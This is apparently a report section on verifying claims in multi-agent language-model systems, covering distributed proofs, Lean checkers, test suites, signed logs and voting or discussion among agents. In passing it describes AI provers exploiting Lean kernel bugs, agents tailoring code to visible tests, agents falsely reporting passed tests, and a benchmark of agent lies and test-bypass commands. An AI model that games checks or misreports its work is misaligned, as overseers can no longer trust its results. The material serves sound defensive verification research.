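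In the model of Kol, Oshman and Saxena (2018), each node sends the prover random bits, the prover answers each node separately, and each node compares its answer with its neighbours' answers. Naor, Parter and Yogev (2018), in *The Power of Distributed Verifiers in Interactive Proofs*, report that this interaction reduces the labels needed to prove that a network is symmetric from about n² bits to about log n. It takes three messages, the first from the prover, the second a reply of random bits from the nodes, and the third from the prover again.

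The following protocol is this report's reconstruction, not the published one, but it shows where the saving comes from. The nodes have names from 1 to n.

1. The prover gives each node u its new position π(u) in the rearrangement. It also labels a spanning tree whose root is a node that moves.
2. The root picks a random number r from 0 to p − 1, where p is a large prime, and sends it to the prover.
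3. The prover passes r on to every node and gives each node a running total for its branch of the tree.

Each node u contributes to the total the sum, over its neighbours v, of

r^((n+1)u + v) − r^((n+1)π(u) + π(v)), modulo p.

The exponents give every ordered pair of linked nodes its own number. The nodes check the running totals the same way they checked the count of passes, and the root accepts only if the grand total is 0.

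If the rearrangement preserves the links, the positive and negative terms cancel for every r. If it doesn't, the total is a nonzero polynomial in r of degree at most n² + 2n, so it is 0 for at most that many values of r. So the probability that all the nodes accept a false rearrangement is at most (n² + 2n)/p. For a thousand nodes and a prime near a billion, this is about 0.1 per cent. The prover sends each node about 100 bits in total, whereas a map of the network takes about half a million bits.

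The prover must choose the rearrangement before it learns r. Otherwise, it could search for a false rearrangement whose total is 0. Even then, a false rearrangement can total 0 by chance, so the protocol is sound only up to a small probability of error.

Naor and colleagues give a general method for building such protocols. If a single computer can check a property in time proportional to n, the nodes can check it together in three messages with about log n bits each. The method works for planarity, for example, which means that the network can be drawn without links crossing. They also give a four-message protocol, again with about log n bits, for proving that a network has no symmetry.

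In all these schemes, the nodes exchange messages only with their neighbours and get information about distant parts of the network through the prover. In a team of AI agents, the prover could be a strong model that can read an entire codebase, while weaker agents each check a few files. Someone would have to state the property exactly, and each agent would have to check its files without error.

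### Language-model agents on the same problems

In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can carry out coordinated procedures on a network. They placed a copy of the same model at each node and told each copy the task, its neighbours' names and the number of rounds. In each round, every agent read its neighbours' latest messages and wrote new ones. After the last round, each agent had to give its own part of the answer.

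The agents had to produce a solution, not check one. They attempted five tasks:

- *Colouring*: linked agents choose different groups, with one more group available than the largest number of neighbours any agent has.
- *Matching*: agents form pairs until no two unpaired agents are linked.
- *Vertex cover*: agents choose coordinators so that every link has at least one, and no coordinator is unnecessary.
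- *Leader election*: exactly one agent declares itself leader.
- *Consensus*: all agents choose the same value, 0 or 1.

The main test used 27 networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents. For colouring, matching and vertex cover, the agents had 4, 5 or 6 rounds, depending on network size. For leader election and consensus, they had 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the largest distance between any two agents. A run counted as solved only if the entire network's answer was correct. The table gives the percentage of runs solved for six of the ten models.

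| Model | Colouring | Matching | Vertex cover | Leader election | Consensus | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 | 75 | 73 | 89 | 99 | 80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58 | 55 | 40 | 96 | 100 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 | 55 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 69 |
| o4-mini | 22 | 33 | 27 | 92 | 92 | 53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20 | 20 | 7 | 56 | 85 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14 | 18 | 8 | 19 | 69 | 26 |

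The models did best on leader election and consensus, although in theory these require the most rounds because information must cross the whole network. The agents' main difficulty was settling on a common procedure in time, which the theoretical round counts don't measure. The consensus scores are also weak evidence of coordination, since agents that all prefer the same value can succeed without exchanging messages.

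Performance fell as the networks grew. Grötschla and colleagues ran Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks of 20 to 100 agents, and at 100 it solved almost none. Part of the decline comes from strict grading, which fails a run if any agent is wrong. If each agent independently gave a correct answer 99 per cent of the time, a network of 16 would succeed in 85 per cent of runs and a network of 100 in only 37 per cent. On the smaller networks, Gemini 2.5 Pro put the two agents in different groups for 96 per cent of linked pairs, but coloured only 62 per cent of networks without a mistake.

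The transcripts show agents accepting false or outdated information. In one vertex-cover run with o4-mini, all four agents were linked to one another, and three of them had worked this out. In the last round, the fourth agent, Jeremy, announced that the network was a star with himself at the centre and proposed that he be the only coordinator. Two agents believed him, while the third kept to the old plan, under which she was not a coordinator. Jeremy was therefore the only coordinator, and the links among the other three were left uncovered. In a run on the matching problem with Gemini 2.5 Pro, two neighbours told each other in the second round that they were pursuing other partners. Both pairings failed, but neither agent contacted the other again, and each finally reported that all its neighbours were taken.

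One more round of mechanical checking would have exposed both failures. If the agents had sent their final answers to their neighbours, a short program at each node could have found the uncovered links and the two unpaired neighbours. The same kind of check works for colouring and for consensus, since all values on a connected network are equal if every linked pair agrees. Leader election also needs labels, such as a root name and a distance, because two leaders far apart can't detect each other without them. AgentsNet had no such check and didn't let agents abstain, so its scores measure how often agents succeed, not how much they could soundly certify.

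Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, kept the model fixed and changed which agents could communicate with each other. In large groups, the success rate fell from above 90 per cent to below 30 per cent when the communication structure didn't suit the task.

*LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on colouring cycles of 3, 5 and 11 nodes with two colours, where the best possible result is one clash between neighbours. If all the agents start with the same colour and switch at once to avoid their neighbours, they clash again. Agents running OpenAI's o3 escaped this loop when some of them decided to wait, while agents running GPT-4.1 nano barely improved on their starting position. A simple rule under which each agent updates with a fixed probability of 30 per cent stayed closer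 to the optimum on average than o3 did. In a small additional trial, agents running GPT-5.1 proposed using their identification numbers to decide who should switch, which is a standard technique in distributed computing.

In *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents parts of a known algorithm and tested them on 15 networks of 16 nodes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, pseudocode for the algorithm's helper functions reduced the typical colouring error from two or three clashing links to less than one. The complete pseudocode helped less with colouring, and it made matching worse than no guidance did. An ordinary program running the algorithm solved every instance of colouring, matching and vertex cover. The agents had 2D + 1 rounds, enough for each to receive a description of the whole network, so limited local views don't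 explain their errors. The agents failed to carry out the procedure reliably. Newer models may do better, since the models in this study and in AgentsNet date from 2025 or earlier.

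## Proof kernels, test suites and signed logs as verifiers

Logical forcing is sound only if every verifier gives either a correct verdict or none. Whether real verifiers meet this condition depends on the claim being checked. A program can be completely reliable about a narrow claim, such as "this command exited without an error", but unreliable about the wider claim its users care about.

### Language models with a Lean checker

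Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, combine language models with Lean so that the models can guess freely while Lean alone decides what counts as proved. Their system has a general-purpose model that reasons in ordinary language, a smaller model trained to write Lean proofs, the Lean checker itself, and a search tool that finds relevant theorems in Lean's mathematical library. It starts from a theorem already stated in Lean and proceeds as follows:

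1. The smaller model writes four candidate proofs. If Lean accepts one, the work is done.
2. Otherwise, the general model writes an informal proof and turns it into a Lean sketch that splits the theorem into subgoals. Each subgoal contains the word "sorry", a placeholder that Lean temporarily accepts instead of a proof.
3. The general model rewrites the subgoals as separate theorems, and Lean checks that together they would prove the original.
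4. The smaller model attempts each subgoal four times. If it fails, the general model judges whether the subgoal is true and correctly stated, and revises the sketch if not.
5. The general model tries to write a short proof of any remaining subgoal, using Lean's error messages to correct it. If that fails too, the system splits the subgoal again, up to a set depth.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the general model, Hilbert proved 99.2 per cent of the problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of school and olympiad mathematics. The smaller model alone proved 74.6 per cent with four attempts per problem and 92.2 per cent with 8,192. Hilbert also proved 462 of 660 problems on PutnamBench, which uses problems from a harder university competition. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks*, Mistral claims its newer model proves all of miniF2F and 587 of the 672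 problems now in PutnamBench.

Such systems can safely make thousands of attempts only because the checker almost never accepts a bad proof. If it accepted one bad proof in 10,000, a model that submitted 8,192 independent bad proofs would have about a 56 per cent chance of having at least one accepted.

Lean's verdicts are also less symmetric than those of the joint checks in the four-step example. When Lean rejects a proof, it shows only that this text does not prove the statement. The statement may still be true, so a rejection gives no verdict on the claim "this subgoal is true". Hilbert relies on a language model to decide which subgoals are false, and that model can be wrong. Its mistakes can waste time or leave provable statements unproved, but they don't affect soundness, because nothing counts as proved until Lean accepts it.

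### A correct proof of the wrong statement

*The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaboration that used Lean, notes that Lean does not guard against false statements written by its users or by AI tools. A user or tool may assume something false, or may state a goal that differs from the intended one. Subtraction of natural numbers is a common source of error because Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. If a translator uses natural numbers to formalize "income minus spending is never negative", Lean can prove the result even though the original claim is false for anyone who spends more than they earn.

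In the *Turing Agent* test, roughly four in ten formal statements failed a language model's review of their meaning, though the true rate of mistranslation could be higher or lower.

Repeated review by AI does not reliably find these errors. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project that formalized part of statistical learning theory, reports three wrongly stated goals that survived several rounds of an AI agent's own review. One bounded the area under a curve by a single rectangle, which works if the curve only falls but can fail if it rises and falls. The agent could not prove these goals and kept proposing larger rewrites of the proofs until a human constructed counterexamples.

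Lean worked correctly in these three cases, because a false goal has no valid proof and so stays unproved. A goal that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will certify it with no sign of a problem. *AI4SLT* recommends that a human review every target statement before anyone tries to prove it.

A proof about software also leaves a gap, because it covers a mathematical model of how the program runs, and the actual machine may behave differently. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) considers claims of the form "no input ever makes this program violate its safety rule". If such a claim were false, some input would violate the rule, and a finite calculation could prove it. A logic that also proved the claim would contradict itself, so a claim of this form that is proved in a consistent logic is true of the model. *Who Watches the Watchers* examines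 lean-zip, a data-compression library that ten agents wrote and proved correct. It reports bugs in the runtime beneath the verified code and in a parser that nobody had verified, but none in the verified code itself.

### When Lean accepts a false proof

Some false proofs get past Lean without any error in its kernel, the core program that checks each step. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in versions before 4.20.0 that let a command for finding useful theorems report success without producing a kernel-checked theorem. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports a proof by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B that appears to have exploited this bug. The proof looked like ordinary induction, but its main step fell back on the faulty command, and it no longer compiled without that fallback. Hilbert used version 4.15.0, an affected version, but that alone is not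 evidence that any of its proofs were wrong.

Lean can also run compiled code and trust the answer, but then the trusted software includes the whole compiler as well as the small kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed as correct. The proof relied on trusting the compiler and exploited a flaw in a function that cuts strings into pieces.

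The kernel also had several bugs in 2026. In July, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix for one that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes an account saying that Kumar had produced it with AI assistance. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) used the same flaw to prove that 0 = 1, with the strictest checking turned on and no added axioms.

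A natural safeguard is to recheck proofs with an independently written program, such as nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describe how nanoda handled four of the bugs.

| Flaw in Lean | Version that fixed it | What happened with nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel did not fully check certain nested data types | 4.32.2 | It lacked this flaw, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit it and a separate nanoda bug together |
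| A cache made the answer to "are these expressions equal?" depend on earlier questions | 4.33.1 | It caught both known exploits |
| The kernel treated some malformed expressions as ordinary data | 4.33.1 | It accepted the false proof too |
| A counter overflowed and corrupted memory | 4.33.1 | It did not have the flaw |

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the last three after using the company's internal models to search for flaws. All three require deliberately constructed input, so they give little reason to doubt proofs that mathematicians wrote in good faith. There is more reason to doubt proofs from AI provers, because training that rewards accepted proofs may also reward finding a bug. Brossard quotes Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, as saying that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

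These versions of Lean were therefore not sound by the strict definition. A current version can come much closer to that standard if its users list the axioms behind each proof, forbid compiled shortcuts and run a second checker.

### Passing tests and correct programs

A test suite can be sound for the claim "this program passes these tests", but developers usually want to know that the program is right on every input. Suppose a function should return the absolute value of a number, and the tests try 0, 3 and 10. A function that returns its input unchanged passes them all but is wrong for −3. A correct function would produce the same test results, so by the argument from two worlds, no sound protocol can certify from these tests that the function is correct.

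Retrying makes such a false pass more likely. If a suite passes 10 per cent of wrong programs, an agent that submits twenty wrong programs has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one through, assuming the results are independent. An agent that can read the tests may need fewer attempts, because it can write code that handles only the tested cases.

Test suites can also fail correct programs. For example, a task might require an error message when a file is missing, while the test accepts only one exact wording, so a correct program that words the message differently fails. Under logical forcing, such a failure can lead the agents to certify a good part as invalid, rather than just withhold a certificate.

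Designers can limit this damage by deciding separately how far to trust passes and failures. If tests demand irrelevant details but cover the important behaviour well, a designer can accept passes and treat failures as missing verdicts. The protocol then stops certifying good parts as faulty, but it loses its main way of locating real faults. If the tests demand only relevant behaviour but cover too little of it, it is safer to accept failures and treat passes as missing verdicts.

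When one agent tells another that the tests passed, even that narrow claim may be false. A language model may report a failed tool call as a success, or it may be following hostile instructions it read on a web page.

### Records that the agent cannot write

Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, proposes a message format that lets an agent prove such claims with records kept by someone else. PCM stands for Proof-Carrying Messages. Its central component is a *signer*, a separate service that holds all the cryptographic keys and keeps a log that agents cannot edit. When a coding agent wants to prove to another agent that its tests passed, the process is as follows:

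1. The coding agent asks to run the tests, and the signer records the request and whether it may go ahead.
2. A separate program, the executor, runs the tests and reports the result directly to the signer. If the agent runs the tests itself, the signer marks the result as the agent's own word.
3. The agent attaches the relevant records to its message, and the signer signs the whole message.
4. The receiver checks the signature and the records without contacting anyone.

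To show that a record belongs to the log, PCM uses a *Merkle tree*. The signer computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each record. It then hashes these in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until one hash remains, and signs that hash. The sender can prove that a record is in the log by supplying the other hashes needed to compute the signed hash from the record. For a log of a million records, that takes about 20 hashes.

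An agent can make four kinds of claim in this way: that a test command passed, that a named person approved a call, that it reached a network host, or that it wrote a file. The receiver marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. "Proven" corresponds to a certificate and "unproven" to abstention. A claim backed only by the agent's own word is always marked unproven. "Failed" means that the claim is malformed, its evidence does not check out, or no record supports it, but does not certify that the claim is false. In Ghosh's tests, two honest agents claimed to have reached a host that had answered with a "page not found" error, and PCM marked both claims as failed.

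Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages from real tool runs, of which 712 were lies of 16 kinds. The receiver accepted 10 lies, rejected 626 and marked 76 as unproven. An ordinary message protocol with no such evidence would have accepted all 712. Of the 78 honest claims with independent records, PCM proved 76. It missed two of the targets Ghosh had set beforehand, which were to accept no lies and to prove at least 99 per cent of these claims. Ghosh designed the protocol, the software and the benchmark, so the results may not carry over to lies Ghosh did not think of.

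The ten accepted lies all relied on outdated evidence. In five, the sender cited a passing test run, although the code had since changed and the suite had then failed. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file that had since changed. Every record was genuine, and PCM correctly proved that the event had happened, but the receiver needed to know whether the result still held. Because the sender chooses which records to include, the evidence can't show that nothing happened afterwards.

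A receiver can reduce this risk by refusing old evidence, or by comparing a file's fingerprint with the bytes it holds. Ghosh also plans a version in which the message must include every later record from the same run, and another in which the executor records the exact version of the code it tested.

A proven test claim is also little evidence that the tests are good. PCM rejects commands such as "pytest || true", which report success even when tests fail. But some permitted commands can select no tests and still exit successfully, and an agent may be able to edit the configuration files that determine which tests run. The receiver therefore has to decide in advance which test commands it will accept.

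The protocol also still requires trust, but moves it to the signer and the executor. Anyone who steals the signer's key can forge messages, approvals and records. But the signer is a small service with a few fixed functions, so it is easier to protect and inspect than a language model that reads text from strangers.

### Two false certificates from one error

A receiver that treats an outdated test result as current can send other agents a wrong verdict that they can't distinguish from a correct one. Logical forcing can turn one such verdict into several. Suppose a proof has three steps, and only step 2 is invalid. The checker of step 2 wrongly passes it, the checker of step 3 abstains, and a joint check of all three steps correctly fails. If step 1 also passes, these verdicts together imply that step 3 is invalid, which is a second wrong verdict.

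| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | valid | invalid | valid |
| Step checker's verdict | valid | valid | none |
| Certified value | valid | valid | invalid |

The joint check shows that at least one step is invalid. Together with the messages that steps 1 and 2 are valid, this implies that step 3 is invalid. The agents have now certified two false values because of one error, and an editor who trusts them will rewrite step 3, which is valid, and keep the invalid one.

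If the checker of step 3 had instead found its step valid, the agents would have had three valid steps and a failed joint check. The forcing rule would then leave no possible value for any of the three steps, so the agents would know that at least one verdict was wrong, but not which one. A cautious protocol could then withdraw all the certificates involved. An extra check on a claim that already seems settled can therefore be valuable, because it may reveal an error as a contradiction.

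Forced conclusions can also be less reliable than the verdicts behind them. Suppose that 30 per cent of steps are invalid, independently of each other, and that step checkers abstain on 20 per cent of valid steps and 20 per cent of invalid ones. They pass all the other valid steps, but they also wrongly pass 5 per cent of invalid steps and reject the remaining 75 per cent. About 2.6 per cent of the steps they pass are therefore invalid. Now suppose that, in a group of three steps, one checker abstains, the other two pass their steps, and a reliable joint check fails. The agents blame the step whose checker abstained, but that step is valid about 11 per cent of the time. This is about four times the error rate of individual passes, because the failed joint check makes it more likely that one of the passes was wrong.

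Other joint checks can spread errors further. When a parity check links each claim in a row of a thousand to the next, a wrong value for the first makes the agents certify wrong values for all the others. A joint AND check that wrongly passes certifies every claim in its group, including any invalid ones.

### How many samples an audit needs

Before relying on a verifier, a designer can measure how often it is wrong. Suppose its error rate is e and an auditor checks n of its verdicts, chosen independently. The probability that all n are right is (1 − e)^n. If the auditor finds no errors, any error rate that would make this probability less than 5 per cent is implausible. Solving (1 − e)^n = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/e for small e, because ln 20 ≈ 3. The auditor therefore needs about 3/e verdicts, all correct, to treat error rates above e as implausible.

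| Error rate to rule out, at 95 per cent confidence | Error-free samples needed |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent or more | 59 |
| 1 per cent or more | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent or more | 2,995 |

If the auditor finds one error, the number rises to about 4.7/e.

The sample must match the rate that the designer wants to bound. To measure the false-pass rate, the probability that the verifier accepts something wrong, the auditor needs items that are known to be wrong. Checking a sample of the verifier's passes measures the share of its certificates that are false, which also depends on how much of the submitted work is wrong. A verifier with a false-pass rate of 5 per cent will issue few false certificates if almost all the work it receives is correct, and many more if most of it is wrong.

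An audit can also establish much less about a particular kind of error than its overall figure suggests. Apart from the outdated evidence, PCM rejected or marked as unproven all 702 lies in Ghosh's test. If those were a random sample of the lies a receiver would meet, the false-pass rate for such lies would be below about 0.4 per cent. But only ten of them used expired permissions, and passing none of the ten is compatible with a false-pass rate of up to 26 per cent for that kind of lie.

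Random sampling is also weak evidence of how a verifier will hold up against an opponent who is looking for weaknesses. An auditor could have checked thousands of ordinary Lean proofs in early 2026 without encountering any of the kernel bugs, because exploiting them took specially constructed input. To find such bugs, auditors need to attack the verifier deliberately, as OpenAI did with its models. Failed attacks are encouraging, but they don't yield a bound like those in the table.

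Large joint outputs require very low error rates. If a team relies on a thousand verdicts and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 63 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance that all thousand are right, the team needs an error rate of about 0.005 per cent, and an audit would need about 58,000 error-free samples to establish that rate. No finite audit can show that the rate is zero, so strict soundness has to come from an argument about how the verifier works.

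### Verifiers that share their mistakes

Adding a second verifier looks like a cheaper way to reach a low error rate. If two reviewers each pass 5 per cent of wrong claims and their errors are independent, both will pass the same wrong claim only 0.25 per cent of the time. If their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both pass it is

e² + ρe(1 − e).

With e = 0.05 and ρ = 0.3, this comes to about 1.7 per cent, nearly seven times the figure for independent reviewers. With ρ = 1, the second reviewer adds nothing.

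Agents that run on the same base model were trained on the same data in the same way, so an argument that misleads one is likely to mislead another, even if their instructions differ. If every copy misses the same 3 per cent of wrong claims, adding copies cannot bring the share that passes below 3 per cent. The goals that survived repeated self-review in *AI4SLT* fit this pattern, although three cases are too few to estimate a rate.

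Separately written programs can also share mistakes. Ghosh wrote two PCM verifiers with no code in common. At first they disagreed on 5 of 879 messages because they read very large numbers differently, which exposed a flaw in the protocol. After the fix, they agreed on all 926 messages, including the ten outdated claims that both wrongly accepted. Both programs followed the same specification, which did not require evidence to be current. Likewise, Nanoda protected users from the memory corruption in Lean's runtime, which it does not use, but not from the logical error that both checkers contained.

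Designers can reduce the overlap by combining checks that work in different ways. For example, a proof checker can confirm each step of a proof while a person or a program searches for counterexamples to the statement. To measure how much a combination helps, an auditor has to give all the verifiers the same known errors and count how many they all miss. Auditing two reviewers separately on 59 wrong claims each can show that each has a false-pass rate below 5 per cent. To show that both reviewers pass the same wrong claim less than 0.25 per cent of the time, the auditor has to test them together on about 1,200 wrong claims and find none that both pass.

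## Language models voting and discussing for several rounds

Many questions have no proof checker or test suite to settle them. A team of language models can still answer such a question several times and vote. The agents can also read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Researchers often call this multi-agent debate, but *peer discussion* is a clearer name because no judge decides the outcome. Neither method is sound, but both can make errors rare if the agents do not all make the same mistakes.

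### A million steps decided by vote

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to help a small model complete a task that one mistake would ruin. The task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

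Their system, MAKER, treats each move as a separate task:

1. It gives the model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. It asks for the next move and the position that results.
2. It discards any response that runs past 750 tokens (word fragments) or breaks the required format.
3. It keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other answer.
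4. It passes the winning position on to the next call.

With k = 3, the system completed the puzzle without a mistake. Most moves needed only three votes, but one took 18 rounds.

A short argument gives the error rate of this rule. Suppose that each vote is independently right with probability p, and that all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping right and wrong in every vote produces a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as probable as its mirror image. Since this ratio is the same for every such pair, the probability that the wrong answer wins is

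1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

For p = 0.99, the formula gives the following results.

| Lead required, k | Error per step | Average votes per step | Chance of a million steps without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.0 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.1 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 99% |

About one extra vote per step raises the chance of success from 36 to 99 per cent. The vote lead a task requires grows only logarithmically with its number of steps.

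Voting works this well only if the steps are small. If each call had to produce a thousand moves, and each move were right 99 per cent of the time, only about one response in 23,000 would be entirely correct, so two matching correct responses would be very hard to find.

Meyerson and colleagues chose a puzzle with a known solution and supplied the strategy, so the run tested whether a model can carry out instructions reliably. An ordinary program can compute every move, and so can also confirm that the run was correct. For a task without such a program, a user would have only the vote to judge correctness by.

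### Errors that voters share

The formula fails if votes on the same step tend to be wrong together. If every response contains the same mistake on one step in a million, the chance of completing a million steps with k = 4 drops from 99 to 36 per cent, and increasing k cannot raise it above 37 per cent. If the shared mistake affects one step in 100,000, the chance falls to about one in 22,000.

More votes can make the result worse. If only 40 per cent of responses to a step are right, the right answer wins 16 per cent of the time with k = 4 and less than 2 per cent of the time with k = 10.

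Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and it got no step wrong both times. By the audit rule that n error-free samples make error rates above about 3/n implausible, the model is unlikely to get more than 0.03 per cent of steps wrong in both runs. But a rate just below that would still mean about 300 such steps in a million, so the trial could not show that the full run would succeed.

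The full run produced shared errors. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there would have been one or two such steps at most, but they found many more when they included very long responses and used a program to repair badly formatted ones. Discarding these responses reduced the number. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for shorter ones, which suggests that the model had become confused in the long ones.

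Voting also helps less when the voters differ in quality. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) examined a vote among three versions of an agent that identifies hazards. The vote protected against the weakest version but was not clearly better than the strongest one.

### Discussion compared with a plain vote

Agents that discuss a question usually vote at the end, so a fair test has to separate the effect of the discussion from that of the vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) did this with groups of five agents by comparing a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two, three or five rounds of discussion. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1-8B, two small open models.

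The seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, school mathematics, professional medicine, formal logic, commonsense questions, choosing the most likely continuation of a text, and predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The table gives average accuracy in per cent when every agent reads every other agent's answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0 | 62.0 |
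| Vote without discussion | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Vote after 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Vote after 3 rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Vote after 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |

Discussion lowered accuracy the most in arithmetic with Qwen, where the vote was right 99 per cent of the time without discussion, 76 per cent after two rounds and 67 per cent after five. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, discussion made almost no difference. On school mathematics, a single agent scored 76 per cent, a plain vote 94.3 per cent and a vote after two rounds 94.0 per cent.

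Discussion sometimes did better than the plain vote. With Qwen2.5-7B, two rounds of discussion raised accuracy on commonsense questions from 83.0 to 85.7 per cent. When Choi and colleagues gave the agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, two rounds raised accuracy on medical questions from 82.4 to 84.2 per cent. With Llama, accuracy in predicting people's preferences was 54.0 per cent with the best form of discussion, compared with 49.7 per cent with the vote.

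These gains are small and partly due to selection. Choi and colleagues tried nine forms of discussion on each benchmark, so the best of the nine would probably score somewhat higher than the plain vote even if discussion had no effect. The gain from assigning roles is more interesting because, on the medical questions, all six forms in which agents read each other's answers directly, without a central agent to combine them, beat the vote. On school mathematics, however, assigning roles did not help discussion beat the vote.

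### Why discussion might leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues also prove that, under their model of discussion, an agent's expected accuracy stays the same from round to round. Each agent holds points for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the agent's points. In each round, the agent reads some answers, including its own, and adds one point to an answer each time it appears.

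Suppose an agent has 6 points for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, and reads five answers that are each right 60 per cent of the time. On average, three of them are right, so its expected share for the right answer is (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), which is again 60 per cent. In a particular run, the share may rise to 11/15 if all five answers are right or fall to 6/15 if none are. More generally, if an agent has S points in total and a share p for the right answer, and reads n answers that are right with average probability p, its expected new share is

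(pS + pn)/(S + n) = p.

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*, meaning its expected next value always equals its current value. The theorem requires the agent's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds at the start if all the agents run on the same model and read everyone's answers.

The result concerns individual agents, but it also suggests why a vote after discussion can be less accurate than a vote before it. If five independent agents are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right 68 per cent of the time. If discussion brings all five to the same answer without changing their individual accuracy, the vote is right only 60 per cent of the time. On a question that each agent gets right only 40 per cent of the time, the same kind of discussion raises the vote's accuracy from 32 to 40 per cent.

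The model's weakness is that its agents count answers and ignore the reasons behind them. A real agent might follow another agent's calculation, find a mistake and change its answer. The model rules this out, so the theorem cannot show that discussion never helps. It describes what to expect if agents give right and wrong answers equal weight. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts.

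To test the effect of giving right answers more weight, Choi and colleagues ran a version in which any agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the discussion. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's average accuracy from 71 to 83 per cent, well above the plain vote. The experimenters had to know the right answers to do this, but a sound verifier could identify them on tasks that have one. Two versions that instead used the majority answer as a guide reached at most about 76 per cent, slightly less than the plain vote.

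### Discussion compared with a second look

An agent that improves during a discussion may have learned from the other agents or benefited from reconsidering the question. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated these two effects by varying what agents read before they revised their answers. Some agents read other agents' answers, some read only their own previous answer, and some read answers to unrelated questions. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B in teams of up to 30 agents, with one round of independent answers and two rounds of revision.

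On difficult arithmetic word problems, individual agents improved when they read other agents' answers. The share that changed from wrong to right exceeded the share that changed from right to wrong by about 8 percentage points. But agents that reread their own answers improved too. Reconsideration alone raised accuracy by as much as 18 points in some settings, and the effect of discussion never differed from that of reconsideration by more than about 3 points. On the word problems, reading unrelated answers helped agents about as much as rereading their own. For teams that run on a single model, Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore attribute the gains from discussion to reconsideration.

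Discussion also made the agents' answers more alike. If ρ measures how strongly agents' answers are correlated, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for complete agreement, a team of N agents provides about as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With ρ = 0.5, thirty agents are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and no team, however large, is worth more than two. On the word problems, ρ was 0.51 before discussion and 0.78 after it. A related measure, based on how widely the answers are spread, valued a team of thirty at about 1.8 agents after discussion and 6 after private reconsideration. Much of that extra variety consisted of different wrong answers, however, so it did not amount to six independent chances of being right. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the agents agreed almost completely before they had exchanged a word, and thirty of them gave no more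 variety than one.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also derive how quickly disagreement disappears. Suppose that each time a dissenting agent reads a majority answer, it adopts that answer with probability a. If most agents already agree and none of them leave the majority, then after t rounds in which each agent reads k others, the remaining share of the original disagreement is about

(1 − a)^(kt).

With a = 0.1, two rounds with four colleagues leave 43 per cent of the disagreement, as do four rounds with two colleagues. The formula applies whether the majority is right or wrong, so a consensus that emerges only after several rounds is weaker evidence than the same consensus among first answers.

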